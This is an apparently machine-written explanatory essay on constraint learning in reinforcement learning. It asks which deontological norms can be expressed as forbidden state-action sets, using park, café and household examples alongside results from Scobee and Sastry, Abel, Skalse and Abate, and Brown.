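# Which deontological norms cannot be expressed as forbidden states or actions

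## What a constraint learner can represent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring the results of its actions with a reward function and shifting its behaviour towards what scores well. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an algorithm called a constraint learner receives recordings of people or programs performing a task, together with the reward they were pursuing, and infers which situations or actions they treated as off limits. Each recording is a demonstration, and the person or program in it is the demonstrator.

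Learning constraints from behaviour is attractive because many rules are easier to follow than to write down. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator where the agent trains has no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and a learner that sees only this detour can infer a ban on the lower bridge, though not the reason for it. Some researchers hope to learn moral rules the same way. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) starts from constraints that arise from "morals, norms, or rules". Moral philosophers call a theory deontological if it centres on rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Whether a constraint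 learner can represent such rules depends on the form in which it stores what it infers.

### States, actions and the forbidden set

A Markov decision process can model a woman's morning walk through a park from the south gate to a café. The *state* is everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, here just the square of ground she is standing on. The *actions* are her options at that moment. She can step in some direction or stand still, which also counts as an action (the *null action*). The *reward* is a number for each action in each state. If she wants her coffee, the reward could be minus one per second until she arrives. The model also describes how each action changes the state. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* gives, for each state, the action to take or the odds of taking each one.

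Between the gate and the café lies a lawn, and she walks round it. Nothing in the reward accounts for that. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, account for such detours with a forbidden set, which they define as a set of state-action pairs:

$$C \subseteq S \times A,$$

where $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. A ban on being on a certain square is the set of all pairs with that square as the state. A ban on running is the set of all pairs with running as the action, wherever she happens to be. There are also feature constraints. A feature is a property that the model computes from a state and an action, such as "foot on grass", and a feature constraint collects every pair that has the property. Since "on square 12" and "running" are themselves properties of pairs, state and action constraints turn out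 to be special cases of feature constraints. Unions of sets give compound rules.

Scobee and Sastry give the example of a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the speed limit rules out speeds above 100 km/h, and in a particular car, the engine cannot produce more than 4 m/s². Both limits enter the forbidden set in the same way, so the format does not distinguish legal prohibitions from physical limits.

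To impose a forbidden set, they delete the forbidden actions from the menu $A_s$ of actions available in each state $s$:

$$A_s^C = A_s \setminus \{a \in A_s : (s,a) \in C\}.$$

Some menus may come out empty. An agent in an empty state has no permitted move, so in a model without chance Scobee and Sastry also forbid any action that leads there. That ban may empty another menu, and they repeat the step until nothing changes. (With chance in the model the meaning of an empty state is less clear, and they offer only one possible treatment, which assumes that no demonstration ever contains a slide into one.)

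The recursion expands the forbidden set backwards from failure to include every state from which failure is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, proved that safe demonstrations cannot distinguish this larger set from the failures themselves. A driver who avoids trees also avoids every position and speed from which hitting a tree is inevitable, so the learner recovers the larger set. This affects how the method handles moral dilemmas, which some philosophers believe exist and in which every available act is wrong. A forbidden set can contain every action in such a state, but the method then treats reaching the state as the violation and forbids the last avoidable step into it, without giving any guidance to an agent who is already there.

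### How the algorithm picks a set

Many forbidden sets would make sense of one detour. Scobee and Sastry choose among them by likelihood. From earlier work by Ziebart and colleagues they take the assumption that people pursue reward imperfectly, so that the probability of a route $\xi$ grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\xi)$. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ demonstrations and a candidate set $C$, the probability of the data is

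$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{\xi \in \mathcal{D}} e^{R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}^C(\xi), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi} e^{R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}^C(\xi).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}^C(\xi)$ is one if the route avoids $C$ and zero if it contains any forbidden pair. $Z(C)$ normalizes the probabilities by summing $e^{R(\xi)}$ over every route that avoids $C$. Because the rewards and demonstrations are given, $C$ affects the likelihood only through the indicator and $Z(C)$. If $C$ forbids anything that any demonstrator did, an indicator of zero makes the likelihood zero. Otherwise, the likelihood rises as $Z(C)$ falls, and $Z(C)$ falls most when $C$ removes high-reward routes that nobody took.

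Suppose the park offers three routes: across the lawn in 6 seconds, around it by the path in 8, or out through a back gate in 14. With no ban, the formula gives the lawn a probability of about 88 percent, the path 12 percent and the back gate 0.03 percent. Ten recorded walks that all follow the path then have a joint probability of roughly six in ten billion. Banning the lawn raises that joint probability to about 98 percent. Banning only the back gate hardly changes it, since nobody was likely to go that way.

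Used alone, this criterion is best satisfied by forbidding every state-action pair that does not appear in the demonstrations, which is useless. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each banning a single state, action or feature. In each round, the algorithm adds the ban that eliminates the most remaining probability without forbidding anything in the demonstrations. It stops when another ban would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They also prove that this greedy method eliminates at least about 63 percent as much probability as the best set of the same number of bans.

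The researchers tried the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on a floor that the model divided into one-foot squares. They estimated the reward from walks across the empty floor. The algorithm then located the obstacle from the detours, though it missed some of its squares and marked three free squares as forbidden. The test was modest because the obstacle was physical and the researchers could measure the reward separately, which is rarely possible in moral cases.

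The condition that no demonstration may violate the set is strict: if one walker cuts a corner of the lawn once, the method cannot ban that step, whatever the other walkers do. Scobee and Sastry list this among the limits of their method, and later work relaxes several of its assumptions. Anwar and colleagues replaced the explicit list with a neural network that estimates whether an action in a state is permitted, which lets the method handle continuous positions and speeds. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tabulates eighteen methods, including versions for stochastic environments, partial data, unknown rewards and several agents at once. The form of the constraint has changed less than the methods for learning it. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*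 (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) still learns a function $c(s,a)$ of one state and one action, which the demonstrator must keep at or below zero at every step with probability one.

### Budgets and whole trajectories

A ban of that kind is a hard constraint: the agent may never violate it. The other standard form goes back to Altman's 1999 treatment of constrained decision processes. It attaches a cost $c(s,a) \geq 0$ to each state-action pair and caps the expected total:

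$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \leq \alpha.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. This is a budget constraint, with budget $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ it becomes a hard constraint, and the agent may never take an action that carries a cost. Above zero, violations are allowed as long as their average cost stays within the budget. With no discounting, a cost of one per step on the grass and a budget of 0.2, the woman may step on the lawn once in every five walks. A budget constraint therefore applies to her policy over many walks and does not classify any single step on the grass as wrong.

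A penalty in the reward function is looser still. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state, the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it, and the expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1, say $1 + \eta$, explains this choice. In a new environment where the second path earns only $9 - 2\eta$, an agent with the ban still avoids the state, but an agent with the penalty takes the first path, because it is worth $9 - \eta$ even after the penalty. A large enough gain will always outweigh a penalty. A learned ban therefore better suits a rule meant to hold even when breaking it would have good consequences, so hard constraints matter most here, even though Glazier and colleagues deliberately learn penalties to model people who speed in an emergency.

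*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, which differ mainly in how they handle chance and time. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a cap on expected cost is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of ever leaving the safe states. These differences matter morally when acts carry risk.

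A bigger departure is to put the constraint on the whole trajectory, the full sequence $\tau$ of states and actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[\,c(\tau)\,] \leq \epsilon.$$

How much this adds depends on $c(\tau)$. If the learner computes it from separate judgements of each step, as Anwar and colleagues do by multiplying them together, a trajectory is acceptable exactly when each of its steps is, and the result is again a forbidden set. They call such constraints Markovian because each step is judged without regard to earlier ones. But $c(\tau)$ can also score a sequence as a whole, using neural networks such as those Liu and colleagues mention. A cost of that kind can penalise leaving the café before paying, where each act is permissible and only their order is wrong.

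### Deontological norms and the matched pair

A norm is a rule that forbids, requires or permits some acts in given circumstances. A deontological norm can forbid or require an act even when breaking the norm would have better results overall. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and using his organs. Four more people would live, but a deontologist says that the surgeon may not do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) distinguishes such norms from goals because each agent is to obey them, not to maximise obedience to them. On the most familiar versions, I may not commit one murder even to prevent two others. Philosophers call this type of limit a side constraint, and it clearly resembles the constraint in "maximise reward subject to a constraint". *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical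 Retrospection* (2023) explicitly treats deontological norms as constraints, and its formalism for machine ethics represents a deontological theory as a set of forbidden states. A rule against gambling becomes a ban on one variable ever being true, and when outcomes are certain, no benefit can outweigh the ban.

A constraint learner can represent rules with exceptions as well as absolute rules. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, point out that some deontologists think constraints are absolute, while others allow breaking them to avert a catastrophe. The rule "Do not lie unless a life depends on it" can be expressed as a forbidden set, provided the state records whether a life depends on the lie.

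Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that proviso, especially for five kinds of norm. Agent-relative duties refer back to the person they bind, as when a parent must care for *her own* child. Norms about doing and allowing treat holding a baby's head under water differently from leaving the baby face down in a puddle. Other norms depend on whether the agent intended a harm or only foresaw it. A promise binds because of something that happened earlier. Rights often depend on whether the person affected has consented. In each case, the verdict depends on something that an observer who sees only the present moment could easily miss.

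What it takes for a norm to fit can be put exactly. Call a fully described situation, together with what the agent does in it, a case. A model records each case $w$ as some state-action pair $f(w)$ and drops the remaining detail. The norm gives each case a verdict $V(w)$, forbidden or permitted. The norm is *expressible* over the model if and only if

$$f(w) = f(w') \ \Rightarrow\ V(w) = V(w') \quad \text{for all cases } w, w'.$$

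A norm can be expressed as a set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs exactly when cases with the same recorded state and action always get the same verdict. This condition is necessary because each pair is either in $C$ or outside it, so all the cases that a pair represents must get the same verdict. It is also sufficient, because if it holds, $C$ can consist of every pair that represents a forbidden case, and it will then give the right verdict on every case.

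A norm cannot be expressed over a model if there is a *matched pair*, meaning two cases with the same recorded state and action where the act is permitted in one but not in the other. Suppose a park's rule is to keep off the grass unless the gardener has given permission. Two walkers stand on the same square and take the same step onto the lawn, but only one has permission. The model records only the square and the step. If the forbidden set includes this square and step, it wrongly rules out the walker with permission, and if it doesn't, it wrongly allows the one without. No amount of data can fix this, because the model doesn't record permission.

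One matched pair is enough to show that a norm cannot be expressed as forbidden states or actions in a given model, but failing to think of one does little to show that it can. The result also depends on the model. If the state included a variable for the gardener's permission, the two walkers would be in different states, which raises the question of whether a richer state would remove every such failure. Without that variable, a budget constraint does not help, because its cost $c(s,a)$ is the same for both walkers. Glazier and colleagues let the cost depend on the next state as well, which separates two cases only if their recorded next states differ. A constraint on whole trajectories can separate the walkers if the recorded sequence includes the conversation with the gardener, but not if the two sequences are identical.

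### Duties as bans on everything else

A forbidden set contains only prohibitions, so duties to act might look like an immediate counterexample. They are not. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the three standard categories of deontic logic, the logic of duty: obligation, permission and prohibition. On a menu of actions from which the agent must take exactly one, prohibition is enough to recover the other two. Permission is absence from the forbidden set. An obligation to do $a^*$ in state $s^*$ is a ban on every alternative:

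$$C = \{(s^*, a) : a \in A_{s^*},\ a \neq a^*\}.$$

Suppose the woman reaches the pond and the state records that a child has fallen in. If every action in that state except wading in is forbidden, she must wade in to comply. The forbidden actions include the null action, so standing and watching is also a violation.

The construction compels her once she is at the pond, but it doesn't stop her from choosing a route that avoids ponds. A ban on those detours would be easy to add if the state recorded the child from further away. The construction also requires the duty to fall due in one recorded state, so it doesn't fit a duty with a deadline. And two duties that clash in the same state will leave her no permitted action and trigger the recursive ban.

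Even when a forbidden set gives the right verdict, it also leaves out the considerations behind that verdict. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes overall verdicts, which reflect everything relevant, from the separate considerations that contribute to them. In its example, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and come across a drowning child. You must save the child, but the promise still matters and helps to explain why you feel you should apologise. A forbidden set can require the rescue but cannot represent the reason to apologise.

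### Expressing a norm, finding it and obeying it for a reason

A norm is expressible if some forbidden set gives the right verdicts, but a learner may not find that set. An expressible norm may leave no trace in behaviour if no demonstrator ever had a reason to break it. Relatedly, Liu and colleagues call the inference problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. A learner that faces an inexpressible norm still returns a set and does not report the problem. With Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, the direction of the error depends on the demonstrations. A single recorded walk across the grass by someone with permission rules out any ban on those steps, so the learned set also allows trespassers to take them. If the recordings include nobody with permission, the algorithm may ban the lawn for everyone.

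A forbidden set does not represent the agent's reason for complying. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that deontic notions such as "right" can apply to policies and to state-action pairs, where a pair is right if it belongs to the best policy, though they grant that applying them to pairs may sound less natural. They also distinguish a right act from a fitting response. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying does the right thing and responds fittingly. Someone who gives the same sum because it looks good, or because most doctors have brown eyes, does the right thing but does not respond fittingly. A forbidden set is compatible with either attitude, or with none. Scobee and Sastry's construction removes the forbidden action from the agent's options, so the agent never weighs and rejects it, and keeps off the lawn in much the way that their car keeps below 4 m/s².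 For many purposes that is good enough. The set can still give the right verdict without representing the agent's reason, unless the norm makes that reason part of what is forbidden, in which case the state must include it.

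## Whether a richer state can express any norm

An optimist about constraint learning can answer any matched pair by adding the missing fact to the state, as with the gardener's permission, which suggests a general argument:

1. If an act is wrong in one case and permissible in another, the two cases also differ in some fact other than the verdict.
2. A modeller can write any fact into the state.
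3. So every norm has some enriched state over which it has no matched pairs, and a forbidden set over that state expresses it.

The argument is valid, because a norm without matched pairs is expressible. Few philosophers would reject step 1. They disagree about which facts make an act wrong, but almost all accept that if one act is wrong and another is not, the two cases must also differ in some other way. Step 2 is mathematically true, because the definition of a Markov decision process does not limit what a state may contain.

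Research on reward functions has a close counterpart. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, consider someone who ranks whole histories, and lotteries over histories, consistently enough to satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Such a ranking has a utility function $u$. If the history so far is $h$ and the next step is $t$, they set the reward for that step to

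$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises them does what the ranking recommends. Bowling and colleagues call this result trivial, and they point out that computing the reward generally requires remembering everything that has happened.

The optimist is therefore literally right that every norm can be expressed over some state. It remains open whether anyone can build that state, and whether a learner could then find the forbidden set.

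### What the extra information costs

Suppose the norm is that nobody may take more than a fair share of a cake. A modeller can express it by adding a variable for "has taken more than a fair share" and banning that feature. But computing the variable still requires the hard part, deciding what share is fair when one guest baked the cake and another hasn't eaten all day. Somebody has to supply the variable's value for every step of every demonstration and for every new situation in which the agent must act. At the extreme, the modeller could add a variable for "wrong" and ban whatever has it, which would express every norm but wouldn't help the agent learn any of them.

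Adding a variable to the state helps express a norm when someone who doesn't know the norm could still measure the variable. "Has paid" passes this test. "The gardener said yes" mostly passes, although permission given as a joke or under threat would be a difficult case. "Has taken more than a fair share" fails. A neural network might learn such a feature from a raw record, such as video, without anyone defining it, if the record contains the relevant facts and the demonstrations vary in them. The moral learning would then happen in another part of the system, which needs its own data.

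A modeller who doesn't know which past facts matter could put the entire history into the state. Take a model with 20 states and five actions in each. Even if everyone starts at the south gate and every action has one certain effect, there are $5^{10}$ possible ten-step histories, or nearly ten million. A million recorded walks would cover about a tenth of them at most, and far fewer in practice because people tend to take similar routes. Scobee and Sastry's method learns from what nobody did, but when each history counts as a separate state, nearly all of them go unrecorded, so a history's absence is weak evidence of a ban. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) sets history-based rewards aside for a similar reason, because the number of cases explodes with the length of the history.

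Adding a short summary of the past to the state is often enough to express a norm. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that switches between a few internal states as events occur and sets the reward accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated office that must complete sub-tasks in a fixed order, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The agent's location and the number of sub-tasks it has completed together determine the reward, which location alone does not. Similarly, a rule against leaving a café before paying needs only one extra bit, which turns 100 state-action pairs into 200, though someone has to know which bit to keep.

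Other norms depend on what *could* happen. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal and give the example of an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Suppose two parks have the same layout, but the back gate opens from both sides in one park and locks behind anyone who leaves in the other. A walker who must always be able to get back to the south gate may step through the back gate in the first park but not in the second. A forbidden set can express this norm within either park, since it is empty in the first and contains that one step in the second. No single set works for both, because the same recorded state and action are allowed in one park and forbidden in the other.

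Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for rewards. They let a reward $R^{\Diamond}(s,a,\tau)$ depend on the state, the action and the transition function $\tau$, which describes how actions change the state. For any fixed $\tau$, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same way. But unless the dependence on $\tau$ is trivial, no single ordinary reward does so for every $\tau$. The state could also describe the gate, but the next park may have a ferry or a drawbridge. The general remedy is to give the agent a model of how its surroundings work and let it calculate where it could get stuck. Abel and colleagues found a related failure, in which a task can be captured by some reward in each of several environments but not by the same reward in all of them. A constraint learned in one place may therefore be right there and wrong elsewhere, even when the norm has not changed.

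Facts about the agent's own plan raise a different difficulty. Two people borrow copies of the same library book on the same day, one intending to return it and the other intending to keep it. Their borrowing records match, and the library will send both the same reminders. Their plans differ, but a plan is part of the agent's policy, not the environment that the state describes. A modeller could still treat forming a plan as an action and record the result in the state. That may be practical for a program that stores its plan as a readable list of steps, but a recording of a human demonstrator borrowing a book doesn't show whether they plan to return it. Their later behaviour is evidence of the plan but doesn't settle it, because someone who meant to return the book may lose it, and someone who meant to keep it may change their mind.

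### The same move in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have long argued over a similar move. *Consequentialism*, in its simplest form, is the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is best. To *consequentialize* a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to take whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, no amount of other good can make up for a broken promise. Dreier wanted defenders of common-sense morality to avoid the paradoxical-sounding claim that people must sometimes do less good than they could.

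Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, argues that the recipe can account well for even the norms that seem least compatible with it. Common-sense morality forbids breaking one promise to prevent other people from breaking two, and many philosophers think such restrictions refute consequentialism. Portmore sees two ways to accommodate them. One is a side constraint, which applies whatever end the agent is pursuing. The other is a teleological theory, which gives each agent the end of not breaking their own promises and ranks it above the end of reducing promise-breaking overall. An end in this sense need not be a later effect of an action, since a person achieves the end of running by running.

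A side-constraint theorist who thinks that killing is sometimes permissible must narrow the prohibited type, for instance to killing an innocent, non-threatening person against their will without producing at least 1,000 units of good, whereas a teleologist weighs the end of not killing against other ends. Portmore credits side constraints with capturing Kant's idea that a person's worth cannot be traded for anything, but he argues that a consequentialism with agent-relative ends and a Kantian theory of value handles restrictions more plausibly. For a constraint learner, the narrowed prohibition is no harder than the weighing, because it is a forbidden set over a state that records how much good the killing would do.

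Brown proves that the recipe has limits. In his model, an agent $i$ chooses from a finite menu $A$ of possible worlds, each the outcome of one available act, and a moral theory picks out the subset $R_i(A)$ of right choices. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right choices are always the highest-ranked ones on the menu. This holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

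- **Agent neutrality:** $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$, so that any two agents with the same menu have the same right choices.
- **No moral dilemmas:** $R_i(A)$ is never empty.
- **Dominance:** if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong on one menu, then $y$ is wrong on every menu that contains $x$.

Side constraints are not agent-neutral. Suppose that in one world you violate someone's right and I violate none, while in another I violate one and you violate none. A side-constraint theory requires me to choose the first world and you to choose the second. Portmore would give each of us our own ranking of the worlds. Brown replies that there is then no single good that we all ought to maximise. Portmore and Brown can agree on every verdict here and still disagree about whether to call the theory consequentialist.

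Dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a theory forbids every violation of a right, and every available act violates one. Then no act is right, but a complete ranking of a finite set of options always puts at least one at the top. Giving each agent a separate ranking does not help, because each ranking also has a top. Incomplete rankings, which allow two worlds to be incomparable, do not help either if, as Brown argues, an option should count as one of the best whenever no other option ranks above it. Every finite set of options contains at least one like that.

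*Satisficing* theories, which accept any option that is good enough, violate dominance. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being of every alternative. On a menu with totals of 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cutoff falls to 80, so the option worth 80 is right even though the one worth 100 is still available.

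### Rankings and forbidden sets

Brown's model also lets us state exactly how a ranking of outcomes differs from a forbidden set. Let $F$ be a set of forbidden outcomes that is the same for everyone, so that the right choices from a menu $A$ are $R(A) = A \setminus F$. This rule satisfies agent neutrality and dominance. It gives the same verdicts as a two-tier ranking that puts permitted outcomes above forbidden ones, as long as every menu contains at least one permitted outcome. If every outcome on the menu is forbidden, the two-tier ranking makes every option right, since all are tied for best, while the forbidden set makes every option wrong. A finer ranking could instead pick out the least bad option.

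A set of forbidden outcomes cannot express a ranking with three or more tiers. If coffee is better than tea and tea is better than water, then tea is the wrong choice when coffee is available and the right choice when the only alternative is water. A fixed set of outcomes must forbid tea in both cases or in neither. A set of forbidden state-action pairs can forbid tea in the first case and allow it in the second, because each state has its own available actions and the two cases can be different states.

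A forbidden set over a rich enough state can therefore reproduce every pattern of verdicts in Brown's model, including those that no ranking can. It can forbid every option in a dilemma. It can also express satisficing norms if the state records the menu, and agent-relative norms if the state records who is choosing. So Brown's theorem limits consequentialism but not forbidden sets. But a forbidden set does not represent degrees of wrongness, so a white lie and a murder count the same if both are in it.

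Expected-utility rankings also cannot represent a hard constraint over gambles. In the park, a hard constraint against crossing the lawn makes the path best, the slower back-gate route second and the lawn worst. Continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then requires some probability $p$ at which taking the path with probability $p$ and the lawn otherwise is exactly as good as taking the back gate for certain. No such $p$ exists, because any chance of crossing the lawn makes the gamble worse than the back gate, and with no chance of it the gamble is simply the path, which is better. No amount of time saved can therefore make up for any chance of crossing the lawn.

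Budget constraints can also violate the independence axiom, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Under her budget of one crossing in five walks, the woman may not cross the lawn every time, so always taking the path is better. But suppose each option is mixed with the path, so that she takes the original option on one walk in five and the path on the other four. The mixture with the lawn is within the budget and averages 7.6 seconds, against 8 for the path alone, so it is now the better option. Bowling and colleagues show with their own small example that constrained decision processes can violate both axioms.

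### What memoryless rewards and constraints leave out

A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step, usually the state and action. Some goals are easy to express this way, such as following one particular policy that always takes the same action in the same state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the reward can be +1 for following the policy and −1 for anything else. A forbidden set can express the same goal by banning every departure from the policy.

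The difficulty begins when several policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One abstract counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state.

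A household version shows why it works. Every weekend a parent assigns the washing-up to Ann or Ben on Saturday and again on Sunday. Fairness requires each child to do one evening, and the state records only the day. Of the four fixed policies, two are fair (Ann then Ben, or Ben then Ann) and two give one child all the work. A Markov reward depends only on the day and the child, so the total discounted reward $V$ of a policy is a Saturday part plus a Sunday part. It follows that

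$$V(\text{Ann},\text{Ben}) + V(\text{Ben},\text{Ann}) = V(\text{Ann},\text{Ann}) + V(\text{Ben},\text{Ben}).$$

If both fair policies scored higher than both unfair ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can separate the fair policies from the unfair ones.

A forbidden set fails for an even simpler reason. To allow both fair policies, it must allow either child on either day, which leaves nothing to forbid. In general, if a forbidden set allows two policies, it also allows any policy that copies one of them in some states and the other in the rest. This household has 15 non-empty sets of fixed policies, and forbidden sets can express only nine of them. The problem goes away if Sunday's state records who washed up on Saturday, since the set can then forbid assigning the same child again. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel's group solves the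 abstract version in the same way, by constructing a larger state.

Such cases are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and the share of these sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Randomly drawn sets are not moral norms, so the experiment doesn't show how often a norm would fail, but it suggests that norms allowing very different ways of complying, such as taking turns, are more likely to.

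Skalse and Abate studied when a single Markov reward can replace several. They required it to reproduce the full ordering of policies, arguing that real agents rarely find the best policy and so need the others ranked correctly too. They proved that only a weighted sum of the original rewards can do this. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that ranks policies by one reward and uses a second only to break ties, unless the second never changes the ranking. Dreier's method for representing absolute bans needs this strict priority. Nor can a single Markov reward express maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another, apart from degenerate cases such as a minimum that every policy meets. Adjusting the size of a penalty therefore cannot, in general, turn a constraint into a reward.

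Several constraints together can express more. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each step several reward numbers and sets a minimum for the expected total of each. These are budget constraints with minimums instead of caps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted number of evenings that Ben washes up is 0 or 10 under the unfair policies and about 4.7 or 5.3 under the fair ones. Requiring a total of at least 2 and at most 8 separates the fair policies from the unfair ones, and Miura's solution to the abstract counterexample amounts to this. He proves that such constraints can separate any set of acceptable fixed policies from any set of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy has the same discounted count of every action in every state as an unacceptable one. This never requires more constraints than there are unacceptable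 policies.

The result doesn't extend to policies that involve chance. A parent who tosses a coin each evening gives Ben a discounted total of 5 on average, well within the limits, yet on half of all weekends one child does both evenings. Another theorem of Miura's implies that any collection of budget constraints that allows both fair policies also allows the coin-tossing policy, because on average this parent makes each assignment exactly as often as a parent who picks one of the two fair policies at random and sticks to it.

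Later work mostly adds information about the past to the state. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who add a running total to the state so that an agent can aim to keep that total within a range. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective, including reward machines and temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". They found none that was both more expressive than the others and straightforward to optimise. Abel and Ho also note that Markov rewards are popular largely because they are computationally convenient.

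### A scale of information

These results suggest sorting norms by the information that their verdicts require. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the current state and action, $T$ the way the environment responds to actions, and $p$ the agent's plan, meaning the further steps it intends and what each is for. Four increasingly detailed records of a case $w$ are

$$f_1(w) = (s_t, a_t), \quad f_2(w) = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t), \quad f_3(w) = (f_2(w), T), \quad f_4(w) = (f_3(w), p).$$

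A norm's place on the scale is the first record over which it has no matched pairs.

| Information needed | Example | What a learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present state | Keep off the lawn | Records of where people went |
| History | Pay before leaving the café | The relevant facts about the past, or a great many demonstrations |
| Causal model | Do not go where you cannot get back | A model of how the environment works, or demonstrations from environments that work differently |
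| The agent's plan | Do not borrow a book that you intend to keep | Access to the demonstrator's plans |

A norm doesn't always use everything in the record it requires. The rule about the back gate, for example, needs the causal model but not the history of the walk. A designer can also copy information from a later row into the present state, as the "has paid" variable does for the café. This saves the learner work, but it doesn't change the norm's place on the scale, because someone must still get the fact from its original source. If only someone who already knows the verdict could fill in a variable, adding that variable doesn't change the norm's place either. Otherwise, a variable for "wrong" would put every norm in the first row.

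## Duties that refer to the agent

An agent-relative norm such as "care for your own child" requires Alice to look after one child and Bob to look after another. The simplest norms of this kind can be expressed using only the present state and action, although a state has no obvious way to represent the word "your".

*Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (Hammerton, 2017) traces the distinction to Thomas Nagel, who in 1970 separated reasons whose general form mentions the person who has them from those whose general form does not. Derek Parfit later coined the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" and offered an intuitive test: an agent-relative rule gives different people different aims, while an agent-neutral rule gives everyone the same one. "Do not kill innocent people" gives Alfred the aim that Alfred does not kill and Sita the aim that Sita does not. "Minimise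 the killing of innocent people" gives them both the same aim, and Alfred may have to kill someone to achieve it.

Pronouns are a poor guide. "Do not kill" has none and is agent-relative, while "see to it that parents care for their children" has one and is agent-neutral. In 1991 McNaughton and Rawling proposed a test of logical form instead. They rewrite each rule as "every agent $x$ must ensure that [...]" and count it as agent-relative if $x$ has to appear again inside the brackets. Hammerton keeps the test but objects to the verb. A man who shoots at the president and misses by luck has not killed the president, yet he has hardly *ensured* that he didn't. With Hammerton's verbs, the two rules about killing become

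$$\forall x\ \big(x \text{ must act such that } [\,x \text{ does not kill innocent people}\,]\big),$$

$$\forall x\ \big(x \text{ must bring it about, as far as } x \text{ can, that } [\,\text{there is minimal killing of innocent people}\,]\big).$$

### Killing one person to stop five killings

The two rules conflict in a case that *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* calls Mafia. The Mafia will certainly kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth, and killing the sixth will certainly stop them. The agent-neutral rule requires you to kill the sixth person, but the agent-relative rule forbids it.

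A small model is enough to test both kinds of forbidden set. In the starting state, you can kill the sixth stranger or refrain. Killing leads to a state in which the sixth is dead and the five are alive, and refraining leads to a state in which the five are dead and the sixth is alive.

If the learner forbids every state in which someone has killed an innocent person, you have no permitted option, because both outcomes include such a killing. Under Scobee and Sastry's procedure, the ban also extends back to any step that led to your meeting with the Mafia. A weaker ban, on states with more than one such killing, wrongly requires you to kill the sixth stranger.

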